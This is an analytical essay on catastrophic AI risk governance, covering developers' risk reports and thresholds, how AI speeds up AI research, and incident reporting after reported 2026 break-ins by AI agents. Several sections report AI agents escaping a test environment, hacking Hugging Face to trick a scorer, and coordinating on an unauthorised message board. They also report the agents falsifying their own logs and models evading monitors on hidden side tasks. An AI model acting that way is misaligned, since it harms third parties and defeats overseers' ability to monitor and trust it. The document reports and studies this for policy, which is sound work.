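Every actor might have a good explanation to give a forum of the kind Bovens describes. The housing department cut waiting times, the developer sold a product that worked, and the councillors voted in public. A gradual loss of influence seems to belong to a class of risks that Chin (2025) describes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, which arise when many parties interact and nobody can trace the harm to a single one of them.

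A forum could still ask each organisation whether it would be able to take back the decisions it has delegated. An organisation can answer that question today, before any harm has occurred, and a wrong answer would be a failure of its own. In practice, a legislature could require public bodies to:

- name the staff who would take over if the AI stopped, and test them every year;
- keep records in a form that those staff or another supplier could use;
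- give every delegation an expiry date, so that someone has to justify renewing it;
- give people reasons for a decision, and an appeal to a person with the time and authority to reverse it.

Existing law covers parts of this problem. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers stopping a high-risk system safely, but not whether anyone could do the work afterwards. EU data protection law lets people contest some fully automated decisions, but a right of appeal can do harm if it exists only on paper. Sahoo uses the term "legitimacy laundering" for cases where an appeals process that almost never changes anything makes people more willing to accept further delegation.

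Keeping decisions reversible is expensive. If the housing department kept 40 caseworkers instead of 20, at $60,000 each, it would pay an extra $1.2 million a year. If it then switched off the AI, those 40 people could handle the 4,000 most urgent cases each week, but another 6,000 would go unhandled. It therefore makes sense to concentrate the duty to keep decisions reversible on those that do serious damage if they are wrong or that involve a choice between values. In some other areas, such as spotting fraud, returning to human decisions might only make the service slower and less accurate.

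Sahoo accepts such waste as necessary to keep people capable of governing, and wants constitutional protection for the budgets that fund it. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful about rules that limit AI. They expect most such rules to delay the loss of human influence at best, because the incentive to evade a rule grows with the amount of money it costs.

Even if every organisation met its duty, their plans might all fail at once. Fifty cities could each name the same contractor as their emergency replacement, and each would pass its annual test. If a fault in a shared AI system forced all fifty cities to switch it off in the same week, the contractor could help only a few. A national audit office could spot this problem in advance by collecting all fifty plans, which no single city has a reason to do.

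## Developers' risk reports and the estimation of rare catastrophes

A sudden catastrophe would be much easier to notice than a gradual loss of influence, but nobody can estimate its probability from past cases. The companies that train the most capable models assess such risks themselves and publish the results mainly in system cards, which accompany a new model and describe how the company tested it. Anthropic also reports on the risks from all its models every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

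### What a clean record can show

Suppose a system has run n times without a disaster. If each run has the same chance p of causing one, the chance of n safe runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with the record, known as the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 runs without a disaster, the risk per run could still be as high as 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about three million runs without a disaster.

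AI has caused no global catastrophe in the four years since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so n is only 4 when estimating a yearly risk. The approximation is too rough for such a small n, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 53% a year. This record is consistent with a yearly risk of either 10% or one in a million.

The formula also assumes that every run carries the same risk and that somebody would notice a failure. The first assumption fails whenever developers release a new model. A model may also behave better in tests than in use if it recognises that it is being tested, a possibility that Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations.

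Anthropic accidentally violated the second assumption. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate Claude. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging of suspicious conversations, so the lack of log entries for those eleven months was not evidence of safety.

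Anthropic later had a Claude model search the contractors' messages, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 red-teaming conversations chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. By the formula above, the 378 could still include about 35 cases of misuse. The red-teaming conversations deserved a closer look because Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job with one of its vendors. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but it has raised its risk rating for February from "very low" to "low".

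### How Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and misalignment, where an AI system acts on aims its developers did not intend.

| Risk | What would count | Judgement on Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapons (CB-1) | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use a chemical or biological weapon | Treated as crossed |
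| New weapons (CB-2) | The model can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new one | Not crossed |
| Automated AI research | The model could replace Anthropic's research staff, or AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress | Not crossed |
| Misalignment | A widely trusted model with sensitive access could act against its developers' wishes and hide it | Risk "low" |

Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 largely by comparing it with Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had assessed three weeks earlier, so most of the published detail is in the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1.

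Anthropic used automated tests for known weapons. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as notable. It scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions where experts averaged 0.22. In a third test, it met every criterion for only one of ten viruses, but Anthropic plans to drop that test because a good score may not mean a design would work.

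No test can directly show whether a model could replace one of the world's few leading specialists, so Anthropic relied more on people's opinions when assessing the risk of new weapons. Experts who worked with the model rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, and none of the experts gave a 4. Two of the three chemists thought the model was as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0.

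In another exercise, five biologists, each paired with an AI expert, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the teams included specialists in plant disease. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This is evidence that the model can replace a good deal of specialist knowledge, although five teams is a very small sample.

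Anthropic gave more weight to the model's weaknesses. The model rarely produced new ideas, went along with poor plans until someone challenged it, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic's reading is reasonable, but other assessors could have interpreted the same evidence differently. The testers also mostly used an earlier version with its safety training removed, and Anthropic suspects that some of the weaknesses were worse in that version. If so, the testers may have underrated the model.

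Comparing each model with the last one saves work, but it can hide a gradual change. If seven models in a row were each 10% more capable than the one before, each comparison would show a modest gain, yet the seventh would be almost twice as capable as the model that preceded the first. Anthropic still has to check models against the original threshold from time to time.

### What "cannot rule out" decides

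Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model crosses the CB-1 threshold. It applies safeguards anyway, including filters that block dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the model. It has done so since May 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed them.

This approach lets a company act without knowing the probability. Suppose the safeguards cost $50 million a year and would prevent $10 billion of expected harm if the model is dangerous. They are worth having if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 0.5%, so the company doesn't have to settle whether that chance is 5% or 50%. But a reader can easily mistake the precaution for a finding that the model is dangerous. In the executive summary for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges the model to have CB-1 capabilities, while a later section says only that the company has "conservatively treated"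 earlier, weaker models as having them.

Anthropic treats doubt as a reason for caution at CB-1, but doubt alone does not trigger the higher thresholds. It concludes "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 has not crossed the CB-2 threshold, though it applies extra biological safeguards. In its August report, it was less confident than before that AI had not dramatically accelerated its research, but it still concluded that the model was below the relevant threshold. Cost may explain part of the difference, because adding a filter is fairly cheap, whereas the obvious response to research that is going too fast is to slow it down.

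### Rating the risk of misalignment

On 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still described the alignment risk from its comparable model, Fable 5, as "very low". Three weeks later the company raised its overall rating to "low", partly in response to its own *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. According to The Next Web, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating to reflect its uncertainty.

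One of the eight main claims in those arguments is that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. Anthropic tests this by giving a model a hidden side task while another model monitors it for suspicious behaviour. In one test, Mythos 5.1 completed the side task undetected in 13.9% of attempts when it could reason first and 22% when it could not. An older model, Mythos Preview, had reached 15% against a weaker monitor. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly better at evading current oversight than Mythos Preview had been at evading the oversight in place when it was deployed. The claim therefore depends on monitoring improving about as quickly as the models do.

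Anthropic also had Claude Mythos 5 review the company's August assessment against internal records. The review took 24 minutes and described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about raising the rating. Publishing the review was unusually candid, but it is not independent evidence, because Anthropic trained the reviewer and chose what it could read.

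"Low" and "very low" are also hard to check because they are not probabilities. One reader may take "very low" to mean 1 in 10,000 a year and another 1 in 100 a year, so both can accept the same report even though their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 100.

### A trial, a survey and a chain of estimates

Researchers have tried three main ways of producing numbers. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps of producing a virus. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the other half only the internet.

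Four people in the AI group (about 5%) and five in the other group (about 7%) completed the core tasks. A later analysis that pooled the individual tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI having any effect from reducing the success rate by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

The trial measured what people could do with their hands, which a written test cannot show, but it was too small to settle the question. By Lehr's rule of thumb, detecting a rise in completion from 6% to 12% would take about 360 people in each group, nearly five times as many as took part. The trial also used models from mid-2025, more than a year before Opus 5.5, and its participants were novices, whereas the CB-2 threshold concerns well-resourced teams.

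Even an exact multiplier would not give the probability of an attack. If 100 groups tried each year and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, there would be one successful attack a century on average, and a multiplier of 1.4 would raise that to 1.4 attacks. Nobody knows how many groups try or how likely each is to succeed, and AI might also lead more groups to try.

Researchers can also ask experts directly how probable a catastrophe is. Saeri and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. These estimates summarise what informed people believe, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against.

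The 18 answers are also difficult to combine. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If all 18 described different causes of the same disaster, it could be as low as 10%. The choice of experts also matters, since people who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the Forecasting Research Institute's report on a forecasting tournament, found that the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predicting other events, put it at 0.38%. Surveys are more useful for tracking opinion, if researchers ask the same people the same question every year.

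Pathway models break a catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each step given the ones before it, and multiply. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), with estimates for the period up to 2070:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act strategically (65%).
- There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
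- Building safe ones is much harder than building unsafe ones that people would still want to use (40%).
- Some of the systems seek power in harmful ways (65%).
- They permanently disempower almost everyone (40%).
- That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The method's main advantage is that critics can say which step they reject. If someone thinks the third probability should be 10% instead of 40%, the total falls to about 1.3%.

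Small errors in the estimate for each step also multiply. If a model has six steps, each with a 20% probability, the total is about 1 in 16,000. If the probability of each step is really 30%, the total is about 1 in 1,400, more than eleven times higher. People may also underestimate how closely the steps are linked. A government that fails to prevent one step is probably more likely to fail at the next. The chain also leaves out any route to disaster that its author did not think of.

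Anthropic's misalignment argument has a similar structure, but it uses phrases such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" instead of numbers. If three safeguards would all have to fail, and each failure is described as "unlikely", a reader who takes the word to mean 30% would estimate a total risk 216 times as high as one who takes it to mean 5%. Using words avoids false precision but makes that disagreement harder to see.

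### How much AI speeds up AI research

Automated AI research is easier to measure than the chance of a catastrophe because it is already happening. The worry is that a developer whose models do much of its research could make progress faster than anyone can check whether that progress is safe. Anthropic's threshold would be crossed if its models became able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerated progress, which the company takes to mean a sustained doubling of the pace.

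Anthropic's main evidence on whether its models could replace its researchers is its staff's experience of using them. Its internal test, CoBench, requires a model to find the causes of engineering problems that staff had already solved. The company thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. But Mythos 5.1 also scored slightly below Opus 5, which staff found less useful for the same kind of work. Anthropic has stopped running its older automated tests because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that the company was now "going on vibes".

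Several measures of acceleration give different results. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models rated the work, so part of the rise could come from a change in how they rate it. The company could check this by having people rate the same sample of tasks.

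The share of work that AI does is also different from the change in research speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed this way, AI would have to do half the work instantly. But Claude also helps with tasks that it does not lead, so the index alone cannot show whether research has doubled in speed.

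Employees give much higher figures. In April 2026, Anthropic's technical staff estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, while the company put its overall speed-up below two. By October, users of its best internal model claimed a factor of about 12, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). The answers came from interviews and informal polls on the company's chat system. An engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait as long for an experiment to finish. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had already criticised such surveys in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which comments on Anthropic's February risk report.

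METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, give the same tasks to a model, and fit a curve for how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes.

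These two figures imply a very flat curve, on which each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. Small changes in the success rate therefore change the horizon a lot. If the model succeeded on 60% of tasks nearly five hours long instead of 50%, its 50% horizon would double to almost ten hours. Counting a few doubtful runs differently can have the same effect. In June 2026, METR published three incompatible horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider the figures robust. METR's current task set has too few very long tasks to test the newest models properly, and METR regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable.

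### One index, several readings

Anthropic also combines many benchmark scores into a single capability index, adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI, and tracks how fast its models' scores rise. According to *Overview*, a digest of the April system card for Mythos Preview, the index was rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on the starting point chosen for the new trend. Anthropic attributed the acceleration to advances by human researchers. By September, it had drawn a different conclusion from the same index, describing Mythos Preview as a one-time jump after which progress had returned to its old pace.

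METR then studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from August to October 2026. On 5 November, it reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's index alone, the figure was 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The system card for another model, Haiku 5.5, had put it at 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released, which outsiders cannot test.

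METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and estimated that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of that increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8, just short of Anthropic's threshold. Applying the same share to METR's range gives 1.24 to 2.6, so the evidence cannot show whether the company has crossed the threshold.

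The estimated acceleration also depends on the period used as a baseline. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's definition as a doubling over "pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". METR instead compared the current pace with a period in which researchers already had some help from AI. If AI had been speeding up research by 10% during that period, the ratio of 1.8 would become 1.98. But METR notes that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration, and that the index favours tasks whose results are easy to check.

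Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), thinks the threshold "has already been crossed". Anthropic had said the opposite in September, when the Opus 5.5 system card reported no sustained doubling due to AI and described outside testing, also by METR, as consistent with that. But METR (2026) says its work on Opus 5.5 was not meant to check compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. METR had ten working days of access, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

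The November study was much deeper, but before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish says the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious because publishing the evidence might increase the risk METR was measuring, but withholding it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stands against its own policy.

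### What holds a company to its thresholds

Anthropic set these thresholds in its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which it can change. The first version, in 2023, included a pledge to pause if the company's models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. A rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed that pledge. Anthropic no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

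Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. It also said that tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company could not put some of the strongest safeguards in place without government help. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks every developer should have to do. It replaces the pledge with regular risk reports, a published plan for improving safety, and approval by senior executives, the board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

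Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people had made important decisions based on the old pledge, and that "nothing in RSP v3 is a commitment" because Anthropic can change any of it. He also cites the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that if Anthropic does not follow the rules it wants for the whole industry, at least while it is ahead, its experiment in self-governance has largely failed.

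Anthropic's argument about competitors is strongest when the company is behind or level with them, because pausing would then do little to slow the field. The argument is a weaker reason for removing a pause pledge in advance, since a company could keep the pledge and list the conditions under which it would no longer apply. Because thresholds are hard to measure, an automatic pause would be arbitrary, but a company's assurance that it is below the threshold is also less reliable.

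The thresholds changed between the February and August reports. The CB-2 threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" people develop new weapons, and now covers only those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says its models may give significant help to the relevant people but do not meet the new definition. They might therefore have crossed the old threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), objects that the new wording ignores other ways a model could help someone develop a weapon. The narrower definition may be easier to apply consistently, but changing the threshold as models approached it makes the two reports hard to compare. Anthropic could address this by judging each model under both definitions for a year.

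Other developers decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the UK's AI Security Institute found a way past the model's safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The institute also had no power to delay the release.

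Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, but it had not done so when the August report came out. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

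## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents and the limits of incident reporting

Anthropic raised its risk rating partly because its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Such break-ins should be among the easiest AI harms to monitor, because each one happens at a particular time, on computers that keep logs, and can usually be traced to one company. If incident reporting doesn't work for them, it is unlikely to work for harms that are diffuse or delayed.

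The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, using a set of practice problems called ExploitGym. Some of the agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July. The company did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

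OpenAI also did not know at first that its own agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert two days later. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

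### How long discovery and disclosure took

Some dates are known for three other cases from 2026. Anthropic's agents broke into three organisations, in incidents dating back to April. OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry where programmers share code, in May. The third case involved an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

| Case | Event | Company found out | Authorities told | Public told | Lag |
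|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Police by 16 July (by Hugging Face); EU after 20 July (by OpenAI) | 16 July (by Hugging Face); 21 July (by OpenAI) | Detection 7–9 days, disclosure 1 day |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | – | 10 September | – | 84 days from event to notice |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | – | – | 30 July | Up to four months from event to publication |
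| RubyGems | May | – | No formal EU report by 18 September | 11 September (by outside researchers) | 103–133 days from event to publication |

Even for Hugging Face, the detection lag depends on the starting date. It was 12 days from 8 July, when the main phase of the attack began, and at least seven weeks from the activity in May that led up to it. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The disclosure lag was only one day, but Hugging Face had already gone to the police and the public, so the short lag is weak evidence of how quickly a company would report an attack that the victim had not noticed.

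The 84 days in the Medicare case include both the time the company took to discover the event and the time it then took to tell the Australian government. If the company learned of the event in early September, the remedy is better monitoring, but if it learned in June, the remedy is a stronger duty to report.

Anthropic probably spent most of the delay not yet having detected the breaches. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that the Hugging Face attack led developers to identify similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. If Anthropic found its breaches only after OpenAI's admission on 21 July, it took at least 82 days to detect a breach that occurred on 30 April and at most nine more to disclose it.

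Outside researchers and OpenAI disagree even about what happened in the RubyGems case. The researchers said that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Outside researchers also discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki in May and used it as a message board. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the EU's regulator had caught this.

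### What the investigators agreed not to examine

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

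They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. The agents could already produce the answers to the test problems. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. They also altered records of their own actions, so an investigator cannot assume that the logs are accurate, even for an event on a company's own computers.

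The investigation's scope was narrow. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the investigation covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. The period also ended a week before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, so it excluded the company's entire response.

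The investigation is therefore good evidence about why the agents acted as they did, but not about whether OpenAI acted responsibly. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for fuller investigations that would also establish what safeguards were active. OpenAI published its own account of its response but left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, complained that nearly all public knowledge of the attack came from the company responsible for it.

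OpenAI reported that 93% of the problems the agents discussed on the message board were among the hardest 22% overall, and that some of these may have been impossible to solve. It concluded that its agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time to work on such a problem. Other developers can use this finding, which a count of incidents would not have revealed, to design safer tests.

### What each law makes reportable

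Three laws, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act, require developers of the most capable models to report incidents. The RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027, so it covered none of the 2026 cases.

| Law | What a developer must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or injury from tampering with a model, theft of it or loss of control over it; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
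| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Serious incidents", such as death, serious damage to health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
| RAISE Act | Safety incidents, on a definition close to California's | A new state office | 72 hours after the developer determines that one occurred |

Under both state laws, the deadline starts when the company learns of the incident, so it limits only the time between discovery and disclosure. A developer that takes four months to notice a break-in still complies if it reports it the next day, and one that never notices has nothing to report. Unless another law requires companies to monitor their agents, this gives them the same reason not to look for break-ins as Meta's case did.

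A California official told state legislators in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Nobody died or was physically injured, and the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The closest reporting category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Agents that falsified their own records during a hacking test arguably did that. But the deception must also show a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and there is no agreed way to measure such an increase.

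OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, now wants California to extend it to models in training and testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that the company would limit this extension to conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would probably cover the Hugging Face attack, but it might not cover agents that take over a public wiki, which may hold nothing confidential. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that SB 1047, his stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

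Matias and Zhang criticise New York's law for defining the models it covers partly by the computing power used to train them, which is a poor measure of what an agent can do once someone gives it access to a browser or a bank account. They also raise the problem of open-weight models, which researchers at the University of Toronto showed in June could drive malicious software that adapts as it spreads between devices. If someone released such software, the model's developer might know no more about it than the public.

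### Does the AI Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. According to MLex (2026), it is unclear how these provisions apply when a model escapes from a laboratory test and affects real systems.

Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the attack is probably exempt from the reporting rules. Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market, and OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal prototype that it never released. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance answers that another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a product already available in Europe, so OpenAI had duties regarding it. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this attack was reportable but that future ones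 may not be.

The middle position seems the most convincing. Agents using two models took part in the attack, and one of those models had been released, so regulators can reasonably claim that the Act applied. They could not have made that claim if every agent had used the prototype, even though the damage to Hugging Face could have been the same. A reporting duty that depends on which model was in the test is badly designed, particularly because developers usually test their most capable models before release.

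OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack, but a spokesperson for the European Commission told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems. The Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be to require a report, and Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty narrowly. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that it had not, while The Next Web quotes the Commission as saying that it had. The two accounts may describe different dates.

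The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August, after the attack. It can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. It first asked the largest developers how they use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor models already on the market. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

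In Lisbon that month, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, explained why those questions were needed. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, she said that the companies had filed reports but the Commission still had no overall picture. She said it had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. She added that the Commission could open formal investigations. California's attorney general has already announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack.

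### What incident databases count

Researchers might hope to track incidents through the press, which is how regulators learn of some cases. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically collects and classifies news reports about AI incidents. Volunteers maintain other databases, such as the AI Incident Database, to which anyone can submit a case.

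These databases count only the incidents that somebody noticed and published. Suppose that 1,000 incidents happen each year and newspapers cover 5% of them, adding 50 entries to a database. If editors become more interested in AI and cover 10% the next year, the database gains 100. A reader could conclude that AI had become twice as dangerous, although only the coverage had changed. Interest could also fade as break-ins became routine, and entries might then fall while incidents rose.

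Incident records can also mislead when they use the date an incident was disclosed instead of the date it happened. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) uses 21 July, the date of OpenAI's admission, not the date of the attack. The ten-day gap matters little, but dating RubyGems by its news coverage would move an event from May to September. If several old cases came to light together, they would look like a sudden wave of new ones.

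According to the entry's AI-written summary, the agents broke in to cheat on a cybersecurity test. This is roughly correct, but it omits the later finding that the agents were after the scorer and not the answers, which anyone trying to prevent a repeat would need to know.

Statisticians can estimate how many incidents are missing by comparing two lists. Suppose a regulator has 40 incidents, outside researchers have 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The regulator has found 12 of the researchers' 30, or 40%. If it has found the same share of all incidents, the total is about 100. But this works only if the lists are independent. If both groups get their cases from the same newspapers, the overlap might be 24, and the estimate would fall to 50 even though the true total was still 100. Regulators would learn more from lists drawn from different sources, such as reports by companies, reports by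 victims and searches by outside researchers.

### Proposals and older reporting systems

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026 by a research organisation that studies AI policy, makes seven recommendations for state and EU rules:

- extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
- include incidents during training, testing and internal use;
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases;
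- make it easier to establish whose agent did something;
- specify what data developers must preserve;
- test "safe harbours", which protect companies that report early and candidly;
- require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

The second recommendation would close the gap that left the Hugging Face attack outside SB 53 and possibly outside the AI Act. The fourth would have helped Hugging Face, which knew for at least five days that an AI agent had attacked it without knowing whose it was. The third and fifth would matter most for accountability, because an investigator with legal powers could have asked what OpenAI knew in May, if the records still existed.

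*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises draft EU guidance for assuming that one system causes one event. The guidance covers a separate reporting duty, for AI in high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure. The article gives the example of pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, which reacted to each other and pushed prices up without any agreement between the sellers. Each algorithm might have worked as intended, so no seller would have had a malfunction to report. The critique also applies to an attacker who splits a crime into many harmless-looking requests, none of which would count as an incident on its own.

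The Hugging Face attack involved 700 agents, but one company ran all of them, so it fits the assumption better than it might seem to. If agents from three companies had met on the same message board, each company might have seen only a third of the messages and judged its own part too small to report. Fernández Ashman and colleagues want users, academics and whistleblowers to be able to report incidents too. That would have suited the RubyGems and wiki incidents, which outsiders found.

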